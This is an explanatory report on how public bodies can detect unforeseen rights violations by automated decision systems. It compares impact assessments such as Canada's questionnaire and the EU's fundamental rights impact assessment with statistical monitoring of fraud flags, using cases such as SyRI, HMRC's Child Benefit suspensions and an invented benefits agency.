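# Detecting unanticipated rights violations in automated decision-making systems

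## What an unanticipated rights violation is

Public bodies and companies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a job interview, a loan or a visit from an investigator. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or supplies a score, flag or ranking that a human decision-maker uses. Its provider is the organisation that develops it and supplies it to others, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people. Some of these systems violate people's rights in ways that nobody foresaw when the systems were approved, and the problem is how to detect those violations.

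### When a person formally decides

The definition of an automated decision-making system is deliberately broad. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains when federal departments must follow the country's rules on these systems. It covers everything from fixed rules to neural networks, used at any point in the process, even where an officer makes the final decision. It excludes software that only applies a criterion already written into law, such as a minimum age of 18.

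The running example is an invented benefits agency that handles 200,000 claims a year. Its software scores every claim and flags 10,000 of them for fraud investigation. The agency suspends payment on a flagged claim until an investigator closes the file. The other 190,000 claims go through without investigation, so the agency never learns how many of them were in order. These are unobserved outcomes, meaning results that nobody sees because the decision itself prevented it.

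Officially, people make every decision at this agency. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) observes that governments use this defence when someone challenges a system. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used software to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave applicants rated as riskier more scrutiny. When campaigners challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it only allocated applications and did not decide them. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, so no court ruled on that defence.

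The defence is weak where staff defer to the score. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision, but they frequently followed the rating. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As Palmiotto explains, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision where it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends.

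A flag can also affect a person before anyone makes a decision. The Hague District Court (2020) considered SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government files to detect benefit and tax fraud. Officials could not base enforcement solely on a SyRI risk report, but the report could stay in a register for two years without the person's knowledge. Police and prosecutors could learn of it on request. The court held that this alone significantly affected a person's private life.

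The best-documented recent case is in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which generally requires the claimant to live in the UK. In 2025 it matched claims against Home Office records of air travel to find parents who might have moved abroad, and between August and October it suspended payments on 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 38% of these claims were fraudulent or incorrect and that 59%, some 14,000, were eligible. HMRC told the auditors that it "did not use automated decision-making", because staff made each suspension by hand. That may well be right under data protection law, but the effect on the families whose payments stopped was the same.

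### Harm, interference and violation

None of this yet shows that HMRC violated anyone's rights. A harm is a setback to a person, such as lost income or distress. An interference is an act that limits someone's exercise of a legally protected right, whether or not they notice. A rights violation is an interference that the law does not justify: no law authorises it, or it goes further than a legitimate aim requires, or its burden on the person is out of proportion to what it achieves. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights a limit must also respect the essence of the right, as the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) points out. (A few rights, such as the right not to suffer torture, allow no justification at all.)

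Sources use "harm", "interference" and "violation" differently. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues) defines harm as interference with a right. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) treats interferences as a spectrum that runs from ordinary social contact to outright violation. The three terms are worth keeping distinct because harm and violation can occur separately. A claimant who waits ten days for money during a lawful and well-run check suffers a harm but no violation. A person whose name sat unnoticed in the SyRI register may have felt no harm from the violation.

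In the SyRI case, both sides accepted that the system interfered with private life, so they disputed only whether the interference was justified under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to The Hague District Court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court accepted that preventing fraud served the public's economic welfare. It still found no fair balance between that interest and private life, because the use of SyRI was insufficiently transparent and verifiable. The State had refused to disclose the risk model. A perfect record of every SyRI decision would not have settled the case, because the defect was in what the legislation allowed the State to keep hidden.

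For the same reason, monitoring a system produces only signals, which are observations that may point to a violation and call for investigation. A signal might be a cluster of complaints or an unexpected disparity, meaning a difference between groups in how often they receive a given decision or suffer a given error. Statistics come closest to proving a violation in discrimination law. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that they may establish a prima facie case, as Popescu Ljungholm (2026) notes in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, but the other side can still rebut it. Courts determine afterwards whether a violation occurred, and often the matter never reaches them. MacLaren and colleagues cite the cost, expertise and burden of litigation. The National Audit Office made no finding on rights in the Child Benefit case. Many suspected violations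 are therefore never confirmed or ruled out, and a deployer that waits for a judgment before acting may never get one.

### The rights at stake

A single fraud flag at the invented agency can affect several rights besides freedom from discrimination, the usual focus of public argument about these systems. Pooling a claimant's records from several offices affects privacy and data protection. Stopping a payment affects the right to property, since the European Court of Human Rights can treat a benefit someone is legally entitled to as a possession. A letter that gives no reasons affects the right to fair procedure, and an appeal that nobody can win without seeing the score affects the right to an effective remedy. *Recital 48* in the preamble to the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also lists the right of defence, the presumption of innocence and the right to good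 administration.

Real cases exist for most of these. On privacy, the Court of Appeal in Britain ruled South Wales Police's live facial recognition trials unlawful. MacLaren and colleagues report that the police had also failed to gather enough evidence that the software did not discriminate against women and non-white people. On effective remedy, they describe Sarah Wysocki, a well-regarded teacher in Washington, D.C., who lost her job over a low score based on falsified pupil results and then lost her appeal. On family life, Palmiotto reports that fraud accusations in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal led to more than a thousand children being placed in care.

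People who build and run such systems rarely think this broadly about rights. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries. Providers and deployers knew about data protection and, increasingly, discrimination, but little about other rights. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. The interviews covered five fields, so each of these findings is based on only a few people, and the AI Act's assessment duties did not yet apply. Even so, a deployer that has never thought of a right is unlikely to collect evidence about it.

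### Four meanings of "unanticipated"

A rights violation is unanticipated if the people who approved the system did not identify its kind, cause or victims. This definition covers four situations, each of which leaves a different type of evidence.

Sometimes nobody anticipated the kind of harm. Suppose the agency's investigators telephone employers to confirm claimants' hours, and the employers learn that these employees receive a disability benefit. The agency had prepared for wrongful suspensions but never considered disclosure. Every flag might be accurate and every group might fare alike, so error rates and group comparisons would not reveal the problem. The only evidence would be in people's own words, such as a complaint that matches none of the form's categories or a remark in a call handler's notes. Real examples are hard to prove, because one would have to show that no one anywhere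 had raised the danger.

More often, the kind of harm is familiar but the victims are unexpected. HMRC knew that its checks would catch some eligible parents, and it forecast a "small additional administrational burden" for them. Its equality analysis noted that women, minority ethnic groups and non-UK nationals were over-represented among claimants. According to the National Audit Office, the checks particularly affected residents of Northern Ireland. Someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned through Ireland across the land border had a recorded departure but no recorded return. The evidence in such a case is a disparity, which an analyst can see only by splitting the figures by the right characteristic. About 800 of the claimants, roughly 3%, lived in Northern Ireland, too few to change the overall figures much.

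A familiar harm can also have an unexpected cause. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of current UK employment, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone suspended a payment. Those staff were not available in time for the rollout, so HMRC used temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. The travel data also came to cover five years instead of twelve months, without anyone planning it. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claims that matched had stayed the same. Other such causes include drift (the population or the data change while the software does not), use of a system for a new purpose, and growing deference among staff. The evidence is a change that someone can date, such as more flagged claims turning out to be in order after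 a certain month, or investigators almost ceasing to disagree with the score. But an indicator can stay steady despite an underlying change, as HMRC's match rate did.

Finally, a violation may surprise only the deployer. The Hague District Court recounts that in 2014 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, objected that SyRI's list of permitted data excluded hardly any personal data. The court struck down the legislation six years later. Such evidence predates the harm and can be found in existing advisory opinions, consultation responses and letters from professional bodies, without collecting new data. A deployer can also make it harder for outside experts to warn of problems. According to the EDPS, when England's exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it but was asked to sign non-disclosure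 agreements.

One event can fall under several of these headings. The gaps in the travel records for routes between Northern Ireland and Ireland were documented, so the trouble there was knowable even though it surprised the people running the rollout. It matters which description fits, because a deployer that lacked the information needs better ways to find it, while one that had it and set it aside needs a different remedy.

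### From signal to remedy

In the invented agency example, an advice centre reports that eleven of its clients, all with two jobs, lost their payments in the same month. This is a signal, but eleven cases out of 10,000 flags could easily be coincidence.

An analyst then looks for a pattern in the 200,000 claims. The software flagged 1,200 of the 8,000 claims from people with two jobs, or 15%, and 8,800 of the other 192,000, or 4.6%. With this many claims, a gap that large is not due to chance. People with two jobs might misreport their income more often, but investigators found that nine in ten of their 1,200 flagged claims were in order, a much higher share than among the other flagged claims. This suggests that misreporting does not fully explain the gap.

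Someone then has to read files to find the cause. The software compares the income a claimant declares each month with payroll data. An employer who pays every four weeks makes thirteen payments a year, so one month contains two, and the software treats the extra payment as undeclared income. This happens twice as often to a claimant with two such jobs.

Only now can a lawyer make a legal judgment. The lawyer must consider whether any statute allows the agency to suspend payment because of a flag, and whether the agency could have compared income over a whole year or asked the claimant first. The judgment can vary even if the 15% stays the same. The interference may be proportionate if suspensions last two days and the letter explains them, but the agency will struggle to defend six-week suspensions if the letter gives no reasons. If most people with two jobs are women, the lawyer must also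 consider indirect sex discrimination.

The fault affected more people than the eleven who complained, and the agency must pay all of them what it owes, correct their records and change the income comparison. HMRC did much of this within weeks. It restored 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November 2025, and from March 2026 it gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before suspending payments. But it offered compensation only to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 the National Audit Office counted 51 recipients, who had received £3,200 in total.

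Deployers can begin with an impact assessment or with monitoring. An impact assessment is a structured forecast, made before a system is used, of whom it may harm and how, together with what the deployer plans to do about it. Article 27 of the AI Act requires one version, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), from certain deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Monitoring means continually collecting and reviewing evidence about a system in use and its effects on people. This evidence can include decision records, complaints, appeals and staff observations.

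There are four main views about where to focus effort. The first is to predict harm through impact assessment before a system affects anyone. The others are to monitor the system's decisions statistically, to rely on reports from the people affected, or to have someone independent of the deployer investigate.

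## The case for foreseeing harm through impact assessment

Supporters of impact assessment want the deployer to work out whom a system may harm before using it. Monitoring can only count people the system has already affected. At the benefits agency, the software flags about 100 claims a month from people with two jobs, and about 90 of them are valid. If the agency needs three months of figures to notice the pattern, about 270 eligible claimants will have lost their payments by then. An official who spotted the payroll fault before launch would have spared all of them. Agencies often cannot fully repair the harm afterwards, either. Back payment does not reverse an eviction, and compensation cannot return the years that Dutch families lost when their children went into care.

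Assessing a system before use also makes the deployer justify it while it is still easy to drop. After launch, a claimant has to notice the problem, complain, and argue with an organisation that has signed a contract, trained its staff and budgeted for the savings. Some violations lie in the design and would never show up in operating data. One example is SyRI's secrecy, which anyone who read the legislation could have found before officials first ran the system.

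The last argument is that a written forecast gives later monitoring something to check against. HMRC predicted a "small" burden on eligible parents, which is too vague to test. Suppose instead that the benefits agency predicts in writing that investigators will clear no more than half of the flagged claims, and will do so within ten days. If they then clear nine in ten of the flagged claims from people with two jobs, the forecast has failed and someone has to explain why. Without a forecast, managers decide whether a figure is worrying only after seeing it, when they have most reason to find it acceptable.

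### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have had to complete impact assessments for new automated decision systems since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. It then publishes the results.

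The risk questions carry up to 169 points. The areas with the most points are the data the system uses (55) and its impact on people (52). The impact questions cover rights and freedoms, equality, dignity, health, economic interests, how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points, for measures such as audit trails, data quality checks and a way to challenge decisions. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

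Suppose the benefits agency were Canadian and its system scored 92 risk points. That is 54% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the system would just qualify for the deduction, which would lower its score to 78.2, or 46%, and move it to Level II. This would change the department's duties, which depend on the level.

| Impact level | Score | Expert reviewers | Final decision | Approval |
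|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | Nobody above the programme |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may decide alone | Nobody above the programme |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A person must decide | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person must decide | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

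From Level II upwards, the department must also give reasons to anyone it refuses a benefit, and analyse how the system affects people of different genders and backgrounds. These duties appear in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and, with some changes of wording, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for amendments that followed in June 2025.

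The advantage of this design is that a department's duties follow automatically from its answers. A department whose system scores Level IV, for example, cannot decide that no outsider needs to see it. But the answers can understate unanticipated harm, because a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, an unknown risk is therefore scored as the smallest possible risk. The Government of Canada acknowledges that risks are "difficult to fully anticipate" while a system is in development.

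### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) does not use a points score. Article 27 of the AI Act applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. From December 2027, they must carry out a FRIA before first using a high-risk system. Whether the benefits agency's software is high-risk depends on its exact purpose. The Act's list includes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, which the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss over several pages. If the software qualifies, Article 27(1) requires the assessment to include six elements, which the agency might fill in as follows.

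| Element | What the deployer must describe | The agency's entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system | Software scores each claim; the agency suspends payment on flagged claims; investigators examine them |
| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | Continuously, on 200,000 claims a year |
| (c) | The people and groups whom this use is likely to affect | All claimants, especially disabled people and families with children |
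| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them, given what the provider has disclosed | Suspension of eligible claims; higher flag rates for some groups; misuse of pooled records |
| (e) | How people will oversee the system | An investigator reviews every flagged claim |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise | Restore payments, handle complaints, report to a named director |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* shows that the last element explicitly covers internal governance and complaint mechanisms. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. That saves work, but a provider is unlikely to know how this agency's investigators behave or who its claimants are. The deployer must notify the national market surveillance authority of the results but, under Article 27, doesn't have to wait for approval, whereas a Canadian department cannot start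 using a Level IV system without ministers' consent.

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to use. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from FRA. The template follows the order of Article 27(1) and breaks the elements into questions. An explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's own duties. How well the template works in practice is not yet known. The Commission has invited deployers to try it on one of their own systems and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

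Article 27 requires a deployer to name the risks but prescribes no method for judging how serious they are. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) provides one. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero wrote this note in May 2026 as expert advice, with no official status, for researchers seeking EU funding. The assessor first describes the project and identifies the rights it may affect, using an annex of examples. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that these examples come from 35 articles of the EU Charter.

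The assessor then rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating combines the likelihood of harm, which depends on how probable it is and how many people it could reach, with its severity, which depends on how grave it would be and how hard it would be to put right. At the benefits agency, for example, harm to the right to an effective remedy is probable because the agency's letters give no reasons, so claimants cannot tell what to contest. It could reach 10,000 people a year, or one claim in twenty. The harm is grave because a household may have no income during the appeal, and hard to put right because the claimant cannot see the score. An assessor might reasonably rate the likelihood as medium, the severity as high and the overall risk as high.

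Under this method, the agency may not average across rights. If it turned the four levels into numbers from one to four, three rights at low and one at very high would average 1.75, which is less than medium. The average would hide the one finding that ought to stop the project. Legally, too, good data protection cannot justify denying someone an appeal.

Many organisations already do a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires where the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment formally covers all rights, but Mantelero, quoted by Rijo, argues that in practice assessors use data protection categories to justify their conclusions and pay little attention to other rights. The benefits agency could pass such a review with secure records and a clear legal basis for processing them, and still send letters that nobody can answer.

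In October 2026 Catalonia's data protection authority released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own method, HUDERIA. It covers risks to democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, and it makes consultation with the people affected a separate stage.

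### What the agency would find and what it would miss

A competent FRIA of the fraud software would identify many potential harms. It would list the suspension of eligible claims, because fraud flags are known to be wrong sometimes, as well as the privacy risks of pooling records from several offices and the possibility that the software flags women, disabled people or ethnic minorities more often. Under element (e), assessors would have to consider whether investigators will simply defer to the score. Letters without reasons would get a high rating under Mantelero's method, and the agency could rewrite them before launch, which alone might prevent thousands of violations a year.

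An impact assessment would probably miss the payroll fault. Officials asked which groups the system may affect tend to think of the characteristics listed in discrimination law, which do not include having two jobs. The provider's documents would not help much either. Claims from people with two jobs make up 4% of the total, so even a serious fault in their scores would barely change the overall accuracy figure. To foresee the problem, someone would have to know both how some employers pay their staff and how the software compares income, but in most organisations different people know these things.

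The FRIA might also miss investigators' phone calls to employers, which reveal that a claimant receives a disability benefit. The software doesn't cause that disclosure, and a description of the process under element (a) would include it only if it covered what investigators say on the phone. The FRIA would very likely also miss eligible people who hear about the suspensions and decide not to claim. They never enter the agency's records, so neither the provider nor the agency has any data on them.

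A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is best at identifying harms that are already familiar from other systems. Most of these harms are foreseeable, but a deployer that has never done an assessment will not have foreseen them, and would face far fewer surprises after doing one.

### What organisations look for in practice

How many rights violations people can foresee through an impact assessment depends on what those who fill it in know about rights. The best evidence is FRA's December 2025 study, which covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Its interviewees had thought about little beyond privacy and discrimination.

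The study also found that none of the providers or deployers had a structured way of taking fundamental rights into account when they assessed risk. They checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some tested their systems for bias. The measures they took in response were piecemeal and often inadequate, according to a summary by the Italian law website BioDiritto. This does not show that a FRIA fails, since the interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, when nobody yet had to do one and many interviewees were waiting for guidance. Some of them expected the AI Act to help them build better systems. But assessors will start from their existing practice, and someone who has only ever checked for data protection and bias is likely to cover only those risks in element (d).

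Interviewees also disagreed about whether their systems were high-risk, and FRA reports that some classified the same system differently. The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list, such as those that perform only a "preparatory task", and providers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies. FRA gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish their country of origin. A provider might call that preparatory, yet an uncorrected error could lead to someone being wrongly refused asylum. If the provider misjudges whether the exemption applies, the deployer may never do a FRIA. So a company with an interest in the answer has to predict harm before any impact assessment begins.

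### Who decides what counts as an impact

Legal and social scholars made a broader version of this criticism before the AI Act existed. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Andrew Selbst (2021) argues that because only the organisation behind a system has the information to assess it, a regulator has to leave it a lot of discretion and rely on its good faith. A company will use that discretion as companies usually do, to avoid liability and protect profits, and may decline to look for problems it would then have to record. Selbst was writing about private firms, but a benefits agency with a savings target has similar reasons not to look closely.

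Selbst doubts that impact assessment will soon lead companies to prevent much harm, but he thinks the documents are valuable even if compliance is poor, because regulators can learn from them. If he is right, the strongest argument for assessment is that later checks need a written record, and the weakest is that preventing harm is better than repairing it.

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues (2021) criticise the word "impact" in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. They studied the history of impact assessment in other fields and concluded that people construct impacts, rather than find them, by agreeing on what to measure and who should measure it. An organisation may then pick measures that it finds easy to understand but that are far removed from what people suffer. The benefits agency would probably record the share of flagged claims that turn out to be in order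 and the average length of a suspension. A claimant would talk about missing rent, borrowing from a sister, and dreading the next letter from the agency. The agency can improve both figures without making much difference to any of this. If it shortens most suspensions from ten days to five while a few hundred drag on for months, the average may fall even though the worst-off claimants are no better off.

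Canada's tool is open to this objection because it scores effects on rights as points. In an early criticism, the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey questioned whether a questionnaire is a powerful enough instrument and noted that the score leaves room for interpretation, according to *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* in Research Money, a Canadian science policy publication. Officials have revised the tool repeatedly since then, and the team in charge calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). The Government of Canada reports in *Progress on AI in government* that the 2025 revision added more detailed questions about impacts and more space to explain them. These additions should help the assessment capture the missed rent, but only if someone in the department has heard about it.

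Mantelero's method avoids the false precision of point scores, and its ban on averaging prevents a deployer from using several small risks to hide a grave one. But it does not answer Selbst's objection, because the deployer still chooses which rights to rate and decides whether a risk is medium or high.

### Widening the forecast

Defenders of impact assessment reply that the assessor need not work alone. Claimants, welfare advisers and independent experts may foresee harms that officials cannot. Among the critics, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues similarly call for affected communities to help define impacts, so that the measures closely reflect the harms.

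The law does little to require stakeholder involvement. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the FRIA, notes that a recital in the AI Act's preamble suggests involving stakeholders, but a recital creates no legal duty. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the Article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants meaningful stakeholder engagement throughout the process and assessments that cover harms to whole communities as well as to individuals. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing assessments to a checklist.

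Canada goes further on expert review than on participation. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department needs 62 to earn the deduction, so it can consult nobody and still lower its risk score. Expert review, however, is compulsory from Level II. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first check the department's answers against its documents. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they stop until the department has dealt with them. They then examine data quality, fairness, privacy and the model itself, and the department publishes their report or a summary. This is a real check on departments that assess themselves too favourably. But the department picks the reviewers, and the guide only recommends including people from affected groups "where possible". A statistician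 and an ethicist could review the benefits agency's software thoroughly without either knowing how supermarkets pay their staff.

A welfare adviser might well know that two paydays in one month can cause problems. In Britain, Universal Credit calculates a household's benefit from its income in each monthly period. Some claimants were paid close to the boundary between periods, so two months' wages sometimes fell into one period and none into the next, and their benefit payments swung up and down. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the government's failure to fix this was irrational. An adviser who remembered that case would probably have asked how the benefits agency's software treats a month with two paydays.

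Outsiders have sometimes seen problems that a deployer did not want to see. The Dutch Council of State objected early to SyRI, and in Amsterdam a council that included benefit recipients opposed Smart Check, the city's fraud-scoring pilot, while it was still in development. But these cases come to mind because the outsiders had a point, so they don't show how often consultation turns up nothing new, or how often officials would have found the same problem themselves. A fair test would have two teams assess the same system, one with claimants and advisers and one without, and compare each team's list of predicted harms with what later went wrong. Participation plausibly widens the range of harms an assessment foresees, but nobody can say by how much until someone runs such a test.

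Participation also cannot help with a decision that nobody has made yet. No claimant HMRC consulted in 2024 could have warned it about moving the payroll check to the end of the process, because the check still came first then. A written assessment could have helped by naming the check as the safeguard for eligible parents. Moving it would then have been a visible departure from the document managers relied on when they approved the scheme.

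## The case for statistical monitoring of decisions

A deployer's records cover everything the system did, including effects that its impact assessment did not anticipate. Nobody had forecast that HMRC would move its payroll check, but the case files still recorded the thousands of payments that staff stopped as a result and later had to restart. Supporters of statistical monitoring want deployers to count such results continuously and compare them over time and between groups. The analyst doesn't need a theory about what might go wrong. At the benefits agency, the software flags 15% of claims from people with two jobs and 4.6% of all other claims, and an analyst can find this difference without knowing how supermarkets pay their staff.

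The records also include people who never complain. A claimant who loses ten days' money and says nothing still leaves a flag, a suspension and a closed file in the records. The records can also contradict what managers believe about their organisation. If an investigator has agreed with the software in 400 cases out of 400, somebody should look at how that investigator works, even though the agency may sincerely tell a court that its investigators exercise judgement.

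### What the agency has to record

All this depends on what the agency writes down at the time, because nobody can reconstruct most of it later. The agency needs five kinds of record for each claim, linked by a claim number.

| Record | What an analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs: the data the software used, with the date and software version | What flagged claims have in common; whether a change in the data or the software came before a change in results |
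| Score, and the threshold for a flag | Whether a disparity was already there before staff did anything |
| Human action: who did what, when and why | Whether staff defer to the score, or add a disparity of their own |
| Outcome: what the investigator found, and how long payment stopped | How many flagged claims were in order, and what the check cost the claimant |
| Appeal result | Whether the investigator's finding was itself right |

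The agency needs these records for the 190,000 claims it does not flag as well as for the 10,000 it does. Otherwise an analyst can describe the flagged claimants but cannot compare them with claimants who were not flagged.

### Measuring a disparity

The simplest measure compares how often two groups receive the same decision:

$$\text{selection-rate ratio} = \frac{\text{share of group A that receives the decision}}{\text{share of group B that receives it}}$$

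For claims from people with two jobs, the ratio is 15% divided by 4.6%, or about 3.3. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment in this narrow sense. A ratio above 1 is bad for group A if the outcome is a fraud flag, while a ratio below 1 is bad for group A if the outcome is something people want, such as a job interview. Many analysts treat any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 as worth investigating. This convention comes from American guidelines on hiring and does not mark a legal boundary in Europe.

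A high ratio might simply mean that one group makes more mistakes. The false-flag rate therefore looks only at people who did nothing wrong:

$$\text{false-flag rate} = \frac{\text{claims in order that the software flagged}}{\text{all claims in order}}$$

The false-flag rate, which measures the risk to an honest claimant, is easy to confuse with the share of flagged claims that turn out to be valid, which measures how reliable a flag is. For people with two jobs, that share is nine in ten. Flags can be equally reliable for two groups whose false-flag rates differ. Suppose each group makes 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are wrong in the first group and 500 in the second. In both groups, the software catches half of the wrong claims, and half of its flags are correct. It then flags 500 of the 9,000 valid claims in the first group (5.6%) and 250 of the 9,500 in the second (2.6%), so an honest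 person in the first group runs about twice the risk. While the groups' error rates differ, no adjustment of the software can equalize the share of wrong claims caught, the reliability of flags and the false-flag rate, unless its predictions are perfect. Someone has to decide which of these measures matters most, and that decision depends on a judgment about fairness rather than on statistics.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes figures of this kind for a fraud model it uses on advances, which are money paid early to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025, when DWP paid 1.4 million advances. The model refers requests it rates as high-risk to staff, who approve or refuse them.

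| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that staff then refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, yet staff found much less wrong with the older group's requests. It also referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. Staff approved about the same share of referred requests from both groups, so an honest non-UK national was more than twice as likely as an honest UK national to face a needless check.

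The oldest group is the most interesting because people designing a fraud model would be unlikely to think of it. People over 66 can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or by moving from an older benefit, and they made up 0.1% of the data. If the data covered close to 1.4 million requests, that is more than a thousand people, and chance would not produce a ratio of 49 in a group that size, although DWP advises caution because the group is small. A plausible explanation is that the model treats unusual claims as suspicious.

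DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, and decided to retrain the model to reduce the inconsistencies. It pointed out that a person makes every decision and that a referral typically delayed an approved payment by one day. So short a delay is easier to justify legally. A larger weakness is that age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could measure. It uses the answers to its optional equality questions only if at least 70% of claimants respond, and too few of the referred claimants had done so. The analysis therefore doesn't cover sex, ethnicity or disability as the law defines it.

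### Finding out about the claims nobody checked

To calculate a false-flag rate, the agency has to know how many claims were in order, including those it never investigated, whose outcomes are unobserved. Ignoring these unobserved outcomes can make a biased system look justified. If the agency investigates one neighbourhood three times as often as another, it will find more errors there even if residents of both make the same number, and the extra findings will seem to confirm that the neighbourhood deserved the attention. If the provider then trains a new version of the software on those findings, the bias becomes part of the software.

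The agency can solve this problem by investigating some unflagged claims at random. Suppose it draws 1,000 unflagged claims from people with two jobs and 1,000 from everyone else, and checks them without stopping payment. In each sample, 30 claims, or 3%, turn out to be wrong. Suppose also that half of the flagged claims from everyone else were correct. The agency can now fill in the missing part of the formula.

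| | Two jobs | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 8,000 | 192,000 |
| Flagged | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Flagged, but in order | 1,080 | 4,400 |
| Not flagged, and in order (estimated) | 6,596 | 177,704 |
| All claims in order (estimated) | 7,676 | 182,104 |
| False-flag rate | 14.1% | 2.4% |

An honest claimant with two jobs is nearly six times as likely to lose money as any other honest claimant. The agency's most natural defence, that people with two jobs misreport more, does not explain why the software flags them three times as often. Adding the errors among flagged and unflagged claims gives an error rate of about 4% for people with two jobs and 5% for everyone else. Samples of 1,000 are too small to establish which group makes more mistakes, because a measured rate of 3% could really be anything from about 2% to 4%, but they rule out a difference large enough to explain the flagging.

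A random sample in Sweden led to the finding that a model disproportionately selected women for investigation. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used the model to check applications to a scheme that pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analysed 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which 5,082 were selected by the model and 1,047 at random. In the random cases, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. Among applicants who made no mistakes, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to be investigated.

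Two measures of the model's fairness gave opposite results for people with a foreign background. The model was right 1.2 times as often when it selected them as when it selected people with a Swedish background, so an official who looked only at this measure might have thought that it favoured them. But among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be under investigation as those with a Swedish background.

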